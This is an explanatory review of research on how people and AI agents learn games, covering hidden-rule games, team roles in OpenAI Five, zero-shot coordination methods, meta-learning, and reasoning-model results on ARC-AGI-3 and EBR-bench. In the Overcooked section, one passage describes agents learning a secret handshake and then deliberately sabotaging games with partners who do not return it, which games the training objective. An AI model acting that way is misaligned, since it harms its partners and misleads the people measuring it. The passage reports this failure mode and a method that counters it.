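If people look for rules while deep RL agents adjust a policy, the two should find different games hard. Pulick, Bharti and colleagues (2022) designed a game to test this kind of prediction in *The Game of Hidden Rules*. The board is a grid of 36 squares with pieces of different shapes and colours and a bucket at each corner. The player has to clear the board by moving pieces into the buckets, but a hidden rule determines which moves are allowed. Researchers can change this rule without changing anything else.

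Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, tested about 25 people on each of several rules. They counted a rule as learned when a player made ten correct moves in a row, which someone guessing among four buckets would do about one time in a million. They also trained two deep RL methods from scratch. People played three to seven boards, while DQN played 4,000 and a simple policy-gradient method played 60,000, though both methods usually learned the rule well before the end.

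| Rule | Difficulty for people | Order of difficulty for both RL methods |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece goes into the nearest bucket | about the same as the others | 1 (easiest) |
| Pieces go alternately into two opposite buckets | slightly harder than the nearest-bucket rule | 2 |
| Pieces go into the four buckets in clockwise order | about the same as the others | 3 |
| Each shape has its own bucket | about the same as the others | 4 (hardest) |

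The order for the RL methods partly reflects how the researchers encoded the board. The encoding didn't show the network that a star in one square resembles a star in another, so the network had to learn the rule about shapes separately for each square. Some of deep RL's apparent weakness may therefore come from its input. Giving the network a longer memory generally helped with rules about order but made the other two kinds of rule harder to learn.

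People and agents differed more clearly on looser rules. In one of these, only every other move had to follow the clockwise order, and any move was allowed in between. Both RL methods learned all the looser rules more easily than the strict ones, but people found the looser versions of the two rules about order harder, even though they were more likely to make ten correct moves in a row by luck.

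Pulick and colleagues suggest that people partly use deduction. A rejected move rules out many possible rules at once. When the game would accept any move, an accepted move provides no information about the rule, and a person who doesn't realise this may take it as support for a wrong rule. A policy-gradient agent only has to find some way of playing that works, so it benefits when more ways work.

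### Knowing the rules is not enough in Go

An obvious weakness of EMPA's results is that its designers gave it the right vocabulary. All 90 test games use the language in which EMPA expresses its theories. The designers also gave the agent a list of objects instead of a picture, and specified which object it controlled and which were walls. Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA could learn to identify these objects itself, but they leave open whether the approach would work as well in games that fit its vocabulary less closely.

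People also bring assumptions to games, so a model of human learning can reasonably include some. But people learn Go, StarCraft II and Baba Is You without being given a list of 14 possible effects. Language models that write programs remove much of this restriction, but they need a huge amount of earlier training on text.

The games are also small and simple. They take place on grids, the player can see everything, and most changes happen when two objects touch. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), who include two of EMPA's developers, agree that existing tests of this type tend to use relatively simple games. They call for games whose rules are truly new or change during play, and for measuring how an agent's model develops as well as its score.

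Another limitation is computation time, since an agent can learn from as little experience as people do and still take much longer. Tsividis and colleagues allowed EMPA up to 24 hours to play each game, while people usually needed a few minutes. They attribute the difference partly to a slow game engine, but Ahmed and colleagues also describe EMPA's inference as slow.

No theory-based agent has played full StarCraft II or Dota 2. Hidden units and other players would cause such an agent the same problems they cause any learned model, and simulating a few thousand future states would cover almost none of the possibilities.

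Go raises a more basic problem for this approach. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules from the start and still needed 4.9 million games, because the rules of Go give a player almost no idea which moves are good. KataGo also has the rules, yet it loses to the ring attack. Learning the rules quickly can explain why people become competent so fast at games where the rules almost amount to a strategy, as in the example with the key and the door, but not how Lee Sedol became a champion with an estimated 50,000 games.

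*DiG-bench* (2026) contains games whose main difficulty is finding the rules. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games when it had to discover the rules, and 69 when it received them at the start.

### Can a trained network contain rules?

A network may learn something like a rule without having a built-in place for it. The Box-World agent could use pairings of keys and locks that it had never needed in training, so it had learned more than a list of pairings. Zambaldi and colleagues also examined its self-attention and found that one part of the network linked each key mostly to the locks it could open. This was still true when they replaced the colours with arbitrary codes, so the network was not merely matching colours.

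Such links show what the network calculates but don't prove that the agent's choices depend on them. A stronger test would change a link inside the network, so that a blue key was linked to a red lock, and check whether the agent then took the key to that lock.

The evidence that people use explicit rules is also indirect. Like EMPA, people go straight to objects they haven't touched before, and they divide their time among useful, harmless and dangerous objects in similar proportions. They also do much better after reading a manual. An agent with an ordinary neural network could in principle behave in all these ways.

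Another test would change a rule after training. If keys became deadly, a person would avoid them on every level after dying once or twice. A network could apply its old rule perfectly on new levels and still need thousands of deaths to replace it, because learning by small changes to the weights is slow whatever the weights contain. Such an agent would generalise well to new layouts but remain sample-inefficient, unless it could revise the rule without changing its weights.

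## Representing teammates, roles and conventions

EMPA and schema networks learn rules about objects, but a team game also has unwritten rules about players. In Dota 2, human teams commonly let their strongest heroes take most of the gold, while the poorest heroes buy wards, which reveal hidden parts of the map to the whole team. Players who have never met expect this of one another. If the player who buys the wards leaves, a substitute who knows the role can take over without knowing anything about that player.

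A role is a share of a team's work and the expectations that stay the same whoever does it. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people understand much of social life through roles. People explain some behaviour by what a person believes and wants, and other behaviour by the rules that come with a position in a group. The ability to explain behaviour by these rules emerges early in development and lets people quickly work out how a new group is organised.

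Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) argue in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that an agent has to follow people's existing conventions to coordinate with them, and that self-play often leads to different ones. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if everyone uses the same one, like driving on the left. An agent with the wrong convention plays well only with the partners it trained with.

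Claims about learning speed are less direct. Lake and colleagues suggest that understanding other people's goals helps beginners learn by watching. For example, someone who sees a Frostbite expert avoid the birds can guess that they are dangerous without touching one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) say in *Too many cooks* that their agents, which infer what their teammates are doing, don't need large amounts of training for each environment and team. Neither argument is about a game the size of Dota 2.

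### How OpenAI Five divided the work

The same network played all five of OpenAI Five's heroes, but each copy had its own memory and an input identifying which hero to play. The network had no built-in representation of roles, and in training its teammates were always copies of itself.

The developers encouraged cooperation through the "team spirit" setting, $\tau$, which blends a hero's own reward with the team's average. With that average written out for five heroes, hero $i$ receives

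$$r_i = \left(1 - \tfrac{4}{5}\tau\right)\rho_i + \tfrac{\tau}{5}\sum_{j \neq i} \rho_j$$

where $\rho_i$ is what the hero earned itself and the sum covers its four teammates. A hero that gives up one point comes out ahead only if its teammates gain more than $(5-4\tau)/\tau$ points between them. At the starting value of 0.3, they would have to gain 12.7 points, so almost no sacrifice was worthwhile. At Rerun's final value of 0.8 they needed 2.25, and at the 1.0 that OpenAI Five reached, any gain of more than one point was enough.

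Something like roles developed anyway. Berner and colleagues report that the agent came to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. They also trained small networks to predict from each copy's memory whether its hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In one game against the world champions, the predictions for some attacks left out one or two heroes, and the recording showed those heroes busy elsewhere. So a copy's memory contained information about its own part in an attack, though this doesn't show that it represented what its teammates would do.

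The developers partly defined one role with a script that decided which heroes bought wards and other shared items, based on the network's prediction of which heroes would end the game poorest.

Human players tend to keep each hero in one area of the map and reassign it only occasionally, whereas OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more. Fixed areas probably help people because they know where a teammate will be without looking. OpenAI Five needed this less because its heroes were controlled by five copies of one network that all received the same information.

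Explicit roles can still help agents that train together. *R3DM* (2025) tests this in SMAC, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which each unit is a separate agent. Its agents learn roles based on how they expect to behave in future, and they won up to 20% more often than agents trained with the best earlier methods. The test measures how well a team divides its work, but not whether a newcomer can take over a role.

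### Human teammates

OpenAI also showed its Dota 2 agent playing alongside people at the event where it beat the world champions. Two commentators faced two others, and the agent controlled the remaining heroes on each side. It had never trained with a human teammate. The developers had considered such a match for The International in 2018 but assumed the agent would need special training, and they were very surprised by how well it did without any.

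Testers said that they felt supported by their computer teammates and learned from them. Sheever, one of the commentators, said a hero had died trying to help her, apparently trusting that she knew what she was doing, when she didn't. "He believed in me," she said. An agent might well behave this way if its teammates have always been as good as it is. A human teammate would probably have noticed sooner that she was in trouble.

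There is little evidence about how well OpenAI Five plays Dota 2 with human teammates. When it played a match with them, both teams included the agent, so the result couldn't show whether human teammates made a team weaker. OpenAI also let the public play alongside the agent in the Arena, but Berner and colleagues report win rates only for the competitive games.

Dota may also be a fairly easy game to play with strangers. Players can see much of what their teammates are doing on the map, and a policy of joining any fight a teammate starts works whoever the teammate is. Strangers have more trouble when the right move depends on a prior agreement between teammates.

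### Two successful pairs that fail when mixed

Suppose two teammates have to capture a flag while also protecting their own. Each secretly chooses to fetch or to guard, and they earn 1 point if they choose different jobs and nothing otherwise. If the first player fetches with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, their expected reward is

$$J = p(1-q) + (1-p)q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1-2q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 1-2p$$

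Pair A starts training with $p$ at 50% and $q$ at 45%. The derivative with respect to $p$ is positive, so the first player learns to fetch more often. Once $p$ is above 50%, the derivative with respect to $q$ is negative, so the second player learns to guard more often, which gives the first player even more reason to fetch. Eventually the first player always fetches and the second always guards. Pair B starts with $q$ at 55% and ends up with the roles reversed.

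| | Second player from pair A (guards) | Second player from pair B (fetches) |
|---|---|---|
| First player from pair A (fetches) | 1 | 0 |
| First player from pair B (guards) | 0 | 1 |

Two pairs of agents from separate training runs can each have a perfect record using different conventions, but if they swap second players, neither new pair ever scores. Researchers call an agent's score with its own training partner the self-play score, and its score with a partner from another training run the cross-play score. If half of all runs end in each convention, the average cross-play score is 0.5, no better than choosing at random.

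More practice of the same kind would not help, because it only makes each player more certain of its job.

### Learning a convention from a few examples

Lerer and Peysakhovich give the agent a few examples of how an existing group behaves and have it imitate them while it learns by self-play. They call this observationally augmented self-play (OSP). Each update follows

$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta J(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

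where $J$ is the expected reward in self-play and $D$ is the set of examples, each consisting of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that a member of the group took in it. The weight $\lambda$ was 1.

In one traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid to reach goals. They earn 1 point for each goal and lose 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 training runs of 800,000 episodes each, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent scored badly when the researchers moved it to a group that drove on the opposite side. With observationally augmented self-play (OSP), an agent learned which side a group drove on from just 20 examples, two from each driver. Those 20 examples were far too few for an agent to learn to drive by imitation alone.

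An agent needs a great deal of practice to learn to drive, but very little information to choose a side of the road. A person who moves from France to Britain keeps their driving skill and only has to switch sides. OSP has to receive its examples before or during training, so an agent that moved to a new group would have to train again. As a next step, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest letting agents adjust after training.

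In another of their games, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and pairs that trained separately could not understand each other. A small number of examples was again enough for OSP. Imitation alone worked for the speaker, which only has to learn three symbols, but failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn to move to the landmark.

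In the third game, a convention was hard to find even with a familiar partner. Two agents on an 8 × 8 grid can collect plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that goes after the stag alone gets nothing, and early in training its partner rarely comes along, so ordinary self-play never produced a pair that hunted. The researchers had to change the rewards to train hunters. With a moderate number of examples from these hunters, OSP often learned to hunt and scored more than two agents that had trained together without examples. Knowing a convention can therefore also lead an agent to a better way of playing that it would not find by trial and error.

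### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of the private codes that agents develop in self-play, in which the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card", whatever its colour, but a partner who didn't know the code would take the hint literally.

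Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prevent some of these codes by shuffling the names of the colours differently for each partner during training. The agent learns the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. With five colours there are 120 relabellings. A hint of "blue" may reach the partner as "red", so a code that gives blue a special meaning no longer works, while a hint that simply identifies a card's colour still does.

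Other-Play needs some feature of the game that relabelling doesn't change. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. They get 1 point for matching on any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for matching on the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two strangers match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that both can tell apart from the rest, and score 0.9. In the flag game, where nothing distinguishes the two players, Other-Play could do no better than choose at random.

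Hu and colleagues also tested their agent with people who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. It scored higher with them on average than the best self-play agent of the time, which averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents from other training runs (cross-play). They had chosen that self-play agent for its cross-play score, so the comparison, if anything, favoured self-play.

Other-Play does not remove all private codes. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested it in three-player Hanabi.

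| The Other-Play agent's partners | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 23.98 |
| Agents from other runs of the same training | 17.36 |
| Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players | 12.18 |

The agent lost about half its score when it played with Clone Bot. The paper's method has an agent interpret hints as if its partner had chosen them without any code, so a hint about blue cards means only that those cards are blue. Agents trained this way lost much less in cross-play and did better with Clone Bot. The method can then add conventions to the literal meanings, and separate training runs tend to add the same ones.

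Even a high cross-play score may be weak evidence that an agent can work with people. Two training runs usually share their program and settings and differ only in their random starting point, so the resulting agents are much more alike than two people are. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether this test is strict enough and how far coordination methods depend on their implementation details.

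### Overcooked and the cost of many partners

In the video game Overcooked, players prepare dishes together in a cramped kitchen. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version to test agents with human partners. Agents trained through self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, partly because they expected their partner to make the efficient move a copy would have made. Agents trained with a model that imitated human players did better with real people.

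A developer without recordings of human play can train an agent with many different artificial partners. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) describes several ways to produce them. One method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains several partners separately and also keeps earlier versions of them, which stand in for less skilled players. Another rewards partners for doing things that the others seldom do.

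A more direct method trains each new partner $j$ to do well with itself and badly with the partner $k$ that it gets on with best:

$$J_{SP}(\pi_j) - \lambda \max_{k \neq j} J_{XP}(\pi_j, \pi_k)$$

$J_{SP}$ is the self-play score and $J_{XP}$ is the cross-play score. An agent can get a low cross-play score without having a different convention. It may learn a secret handshake, a harmless first move that only its own copies make, and then deliberately ruin the game with any partner that doesn't return it. To prevent this, a method called CoMeDi starts some games with a mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then has the agent finish the game with its own copy. The agent can no longer tell from an unusual position that its partner isn't a copy, so sabotage lowers its reward.

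Such training uses a lot of experience. If each new partner has to play with itself and every earlier partner, and each pairing takes the same amount of play, ten partners need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of play, compared with 10 for self-play alone. Loo and colleagues reduce this by having every partner practise in a single world model of the kitchen, which they update as each new partner trains, so the amount of real play grows only in proportion to the number of partners. Agents trained with these partners also cooperated effectively with people.

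Varied partners help for the same reason that varied levels help in Procgen. An agent can rely completely on a convention if it has never met another, but once it has met twenty it has to pay attention to what its partner does.

### Inferring what a partner is doing

People don't usually need twenty practice partners to share a kitchen with a stranger, because they can watch what the other person does. Wang, Wu and colleagues built an agent that does the same with a method called Bayesian Delegation. It considers every way to assign the cooks to the tasks that are currently possible, including assignments in which two cooks share a task. It updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule, as EMPA does with the rules of a game:

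$$P(ta \mid H) \propto P(ta) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, ta)$$

Here $ta$ is an assignment of cooks to tasks, $H$ is everything the cooks have done so far, and $a_t$ is what they did in situation $s_t$. A planner works out how useful each action is for each task, and the agent assumes that cooks usually choose useful actions:

$$P(a_t \mid s_t, ta) \propto \prod_i \exp\!\big(\beta\, Q_{\mathcal{T}_i}(s_t, a_{i})\big)$$

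$Q$ is the usefulness of cook $i$'s action for its task $\mathcal{T}_i$, and a higher $\beta$ means that the agent expects fewer mistakes. Suppose a partner is going to chop either the tomato or the lettuce, which are in opposite directions. If $\beta$ is 2 and a step the right way is worth 1 more than a step the wrong way, a partner who wants the tomato steps towards it 88% of the time. If the agent starts at even odds, one step towards the tomato makes it 88% sure that the partner wants the tomato, and a second step makes it 98% sure. The agent can then chop the lettuce.

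The team compared Bayesian Delegation with versions of it that lacked one part and with simpler agents. All the cooks in a kitchen were the same type of agent and had 100 steps to finish a dish.

| Agent | Difference from the full method | Steps with two cooks | Steps with three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | none | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed beliefs | doesn't learn from what others do | 37.6 | 41.3 |
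| Uniform priors | starts with all possible assignments equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and conquer | never shares a task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | ignores what others are working on | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, watching the partner saved only about two steps, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent's initial preference for assignments that would finish the work soonest mattered much more. Two cooks who reason the same way often reach the same plan without watching each other, much as OpenAI Five's copies could. With three cooks, watching saved about seven steps.

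Watching a partner should help more when the partner is a different kind of agent, and Bayesian Delegation was also the best collaborator in tests with such partners. In another experiment, people watched recordings and judged what each cook was working on. The program's estimates matched many of the small variations in their judgements. But these people only watched, so the experiment doesn't show how well the program would cook with them.

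Bayesian Delegation needs no practice games, but it starts with the recipe as a list of tasks, a full view of the kitchen and an exact model of how everything in it works. A deep RL agent has to learn all of this, so inference about partners alone can't explain the difference in how much practice the two need.

### Allies and norms

In many games, players also have to work out who is on whose side. *Theory of Minds* (2019) presents a model that infers from a few observations who is cooperating or competing with whom, including when people cooperate to compete with others. An agent trained on an online game doesn't necessarily learn the social side of play. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024) compared more than 100,000 human games of Bleeding Edge, a team combat game, with the play of a trained agent. The people often cooperated and competed with one another,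 while the agent mostly played on its own.

Inferring what a partner wants is also different from knowing what the group expects. An agent might infer that a cook walking towards a tomato wants to pick it up, without knowing whether that is the cook's job or somebody else's. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving language-model agents a separate component for learning a group's norms, so that they can cooperate under those norms.

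Deep RL agents can also form expectations about groups without such a component. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, studied agents whose need to coordinate preserved stereotypes from one generation to the next. Roles are useful largely because expectations outlast the individuals who first prompted them, but unfair expectations can last just as long.

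### Teammates and learning speed

There is good evidence that self-play agents can fail to coordinate with strangers because they have learned the wrong conventions. This failure appears in traffic, language, Hanabi and Overcooked, and methods that target conventions reduce it. However, these games are all small. The one test in a large game, OpenAI Five's match with human teammates, went better than its developers expected.

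The evidence about learning speed is much weaker. Go has no teammates, and AlphaStar played StarCraft II one against one, so failing to represent teammates' roles can't explain AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games or AlphaStar's 1,100 years of play. In Dota 2, the agent's teammates were copies of itself, so it didn't have to adapt to unfamiliar ones, but Rerun still needed about 7,000 years of play. Testing whether explicit roles would have shortened this would require training two Dota agents, one with roles and one without, and counting the games each needs to reach the same rating.

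An agent that had to play with any human team would probably need more practice than Rerun, because its developers would first have to train a varied set of teammates for it.

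## Slow training that produces fast learners

Deep RL agents like DQN and AlphaGo learn a game through many small changes to their weights. A network can also improve while its weights stay fixed, if it stores what has happened in the current game and uses that to choose its next action. Training a network to use its memory well takes a very long time, but afterwards it can learn new games within a few attempts.

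### Practising how to learn

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on a large collection of games instead of one. The agent gets several attempts at each game and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $g$ is a game drawn at random, $R_k$ is the reward from attempt $k$, and $h_t$ is everything that has happened in this game so far, including earlier attempts. The sum covers all $K$ attempts, so an action that earns nothing at first but reveals a rule gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. The agent can therefore learn to explore.

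Suppose each game gives an agent ten tries at pressing one of two buttons. One button, chosen at random for each game, always wins, and the other always loses. An agent without memory wins five tries on average. Over many such games, an agent with memory can learn to repeat a winning press and switch after a losing one. It then wins an average of 9.5 tries in a new game, because it can lose only the first.

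That habit works only in games like the ones in training. If the winning button changed after every try, the agent would lose every try after the first, which is much worse than guessing. Its weights no longer change, so it would go on losing.

The 2023 paper *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes Adaptive Agent (AdA), which DeepMind trained with this method on a large scale. AdA moves around a simulated 3D world where hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet. For example, two objects might vanish and leave a third in their place. A program generated the training tasks, and AdA trained mainly on those that were neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, let AdA remember several attempts at a task.

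The developers then tested AdA on hand-designed tasks it had not seen in training. It improved over successive attempts about as quickly as human players, within minutes and without any change to its weights. Its training had taken billions of steps. All the test tasks used the same simulated world and the same kinds of rules, so AdA's speed provides little evidence of how it would do in a game like Frostbite.

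### Learning from what is in the input

Pretraining on text has a similar effect, though nobody has to design the tasks. A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Every document has its own subject, characters and notation, and a language model that picks these up from the opening can better predict the rest. If a "blick" opens doors early in a story, the model can use this to predict what happens when a character with a blick later reaches a locked room. Each document is a little like a new game, and the earlier sentences are the model's experience of it so far. Researchers call the ability to learn from this experience "in-context learning".

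Text also contains much knowledge about keys, doors, enemies and how games usually end. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, typically on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This teaches them to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

### *Reason to Play*

In May 2026 Botos and colleagues compared reasoning models with people, deep RL agents and EMPA, the agent that learns a game's rules as an explicit program. The human data came from 32 adults who had played during brain scans. Each person played six games of nine levels, with one minute per level. The team counts twelve games, six for each of two groups of players, but five were the same for both groups, so there were only seven different games.

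All the objects were coloured squares, and later levels added new rules. In Chase, for example, the player catches birds, which turn into carcasses. If another bird touches a carcass, the carcass becomes a predator that hunts the player.

The team tested five Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes and three DeepSeek models. At each step a model received the full history of the game so far, its own earlier reasoning and a list of the objects' colours and positions, and then chose a move.

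In one run of Zelda, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 began with about 12,000 characters of reasoning, mostly about which square it controlled. It moved up, saw the dark blue square move up, and concluded that this was the player. After its first win, at step 33, it inferred that the goal was to bring the orange object to the green one. Later, after it died from touching a gold square, it considered that gold might be an enemy, despite the name.

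For each level, the team counted the steps up to the first win. They then measured how far each learner's distribution of these counts was from the human one:

$$d = \int_0^1 \big| \log Q_{\text{agent}}(u) - \log Q_{\text{human}}(u) \big| \, du$$

Here $Q(u)$ is the number of steps within which a share $u$ of the first wins happened. An agent that always needed $k$ times as many steps as people would have a distance of $\log k$. With natural logarithms, which fit the medians in the paper, a distance of 0.28 means the step counts typically differ by a factor of 1.3, and 3.07 means a factor of about 22.

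| Learner | Distance from human discovery times | Median steps per repeat win | Levels won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 | 75% |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | 11% to 65% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 | 64% |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 189 | 28% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 40 | not given on this basis |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was closest to people, at 0.28. Seven of the eight models were closer to people than EMPA, which had the games' rule language built in.

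The distance covers only levels that a learner won, so a weak learner can still appear close to people. The smallest Qwen model won 12 of 108 levels, yet its discovery times were closer to human times than those of DeepSeek V4-Flash, which won 59%. The share of levels won, by contrast, can understate a model's ability relative to people's. People moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, while a model had to win a level twice in a row before it could try the next, so one hard level could keep it from reaching any later ones. The appendix gives DeepSeek V3.2 a rate of 87% and people 76%, apparently because it counts only the levels that a model reached.

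EfficientZero's distance of 3.22 includes the steps it spent on three easier levels of each game, which Botos and colleagues designed to prepare it. Its median in the appendix seems to leave these steps out. Averaged over the games, that median is 173 steps to a first win, compared with 73 for people. Slow practice on related levels had apparently made this deep RL agent a fairly quick learner too, though its weights kept changing.

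The reasoning models were slower than people when they had to win a level again. Often a model repeated its first winning route, including the detours, even when it had already described a shorter one in its reasoning. This was rarer in the larger Qwen models and hardly happened in the DeepSeek models.

The models also had some help. The prompt for the main results described in general terms how grid games work and gave hints about discovering rules. DeepSeek V3.2 managed without these hints in Zelda, where it was given a minimal prompt, but people found Zelda the easiest of the games. The games also paused until the models answered, whereas people had to play under time pressure.

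Botos and colleagues also found that the models' internal states predicted the players' brain activity about ten times as well as the deep RL agents' did. This is weaker evidence that the models learn as people do, because the match concerns how the models represent the current situation. They only read descriptions of the game during this test, and cutting their record of earlier play to a tenth made little difference.

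### ARC-AGI-3 from March to December

*Reason to Play* used games that had been public for years, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of new games, on 25 March 2026 and keeps many of the games secret. The full set has 135 games, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

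At each step of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

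The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discards a model's reasoning after every action, The Decoder reports, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI objected to this in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older parts of the session. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without each company's own settings makes comparisons fair. It has since begun to report a second score, with an adapter that lets a model use these features.

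The later results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | best at launch | standard | 0.51% | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.78% | Zeng and colleagues |
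| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | writes rules as programs; public games only | 99% | Zeng and colleagues |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 70.3% | Mowshowitz |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI adapter | 100% | Mowshowitz |
| 4 December | a compressed open-weight Qwen model | competition: offline, one GPU, nine hours | 75.56% | Frieder |

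Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup in November, according to another of Mowshowitz's reviews. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the team Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. Frieder's higher figure comes from the competition's public leaderboard.

The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a successful AI might have to explore much more than a person, but AI no longer needs more experience than people do to learn these games.

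The computation for that run, however, cost about $17,000, while ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished.

The gap between the two setups suggests models failed earlier in the year partly because they forgot. In the formula for meta-learning, the policy depends on the whole history $h_t$, but the standard setup removes whatever the model leaves out of its notes. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. Software from outside the AI companies can also supply the missing memory and structure. Claude Opus 5 scores 30.16% without Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, and reportedly 99.95% with it. But better memory can't explain everything, since scores in the standard setup also rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months.

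Many of these systems write down the rules of a game much as EMPA does. Zeng and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Frieder's agent keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, and its weights are not trained on the test games. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes to record the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them.

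In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) takes this as support for his long-standing view that AI needs explicit models of the world. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is and regrets that so little is public about how the system works. It is also unclear how much of the rise came from training on similar games.

### Ten playthroughs of a board game

Most ARC-AGI-3 games are short, and a player who knows the rules has most of what they need to do well. The research group Epoch AI made EBR-bench to test whether models also improve with practice at a long strategy game. It uses part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through that part and can complete up to 21 objectives. The models receive the rulebook and can keep notes between playthroughs.

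Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported almost no learning by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives.

The models made both tactical and strategic mistakes. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, which left them about half as many rounds a day as the expert. The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, even though most of their playthroughs didn't count towards the score. An experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

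Epoch AI changed its method several times over the following months, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* records.

| Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|
| 27 July | The score became the better of the last two playthroughs, with at least ten runs per model |
| 11 August | Each model ran with two limits on how much text it could keep before summarising, and the better result counted |
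| 22 September | Epoch AI banned one powerful card, reduced the number of runs and added a version with several cooperating agents |

Summarising sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points.

The July change also gave Epoch AI a better measure of learning, which compares a model's score after eight practice playthroughs with its score when it has only two playthroughs and both count. At the end of July, no model tested scored higher after practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. By this measure, the models had begun to learn from playing, using only their notes and summaries.

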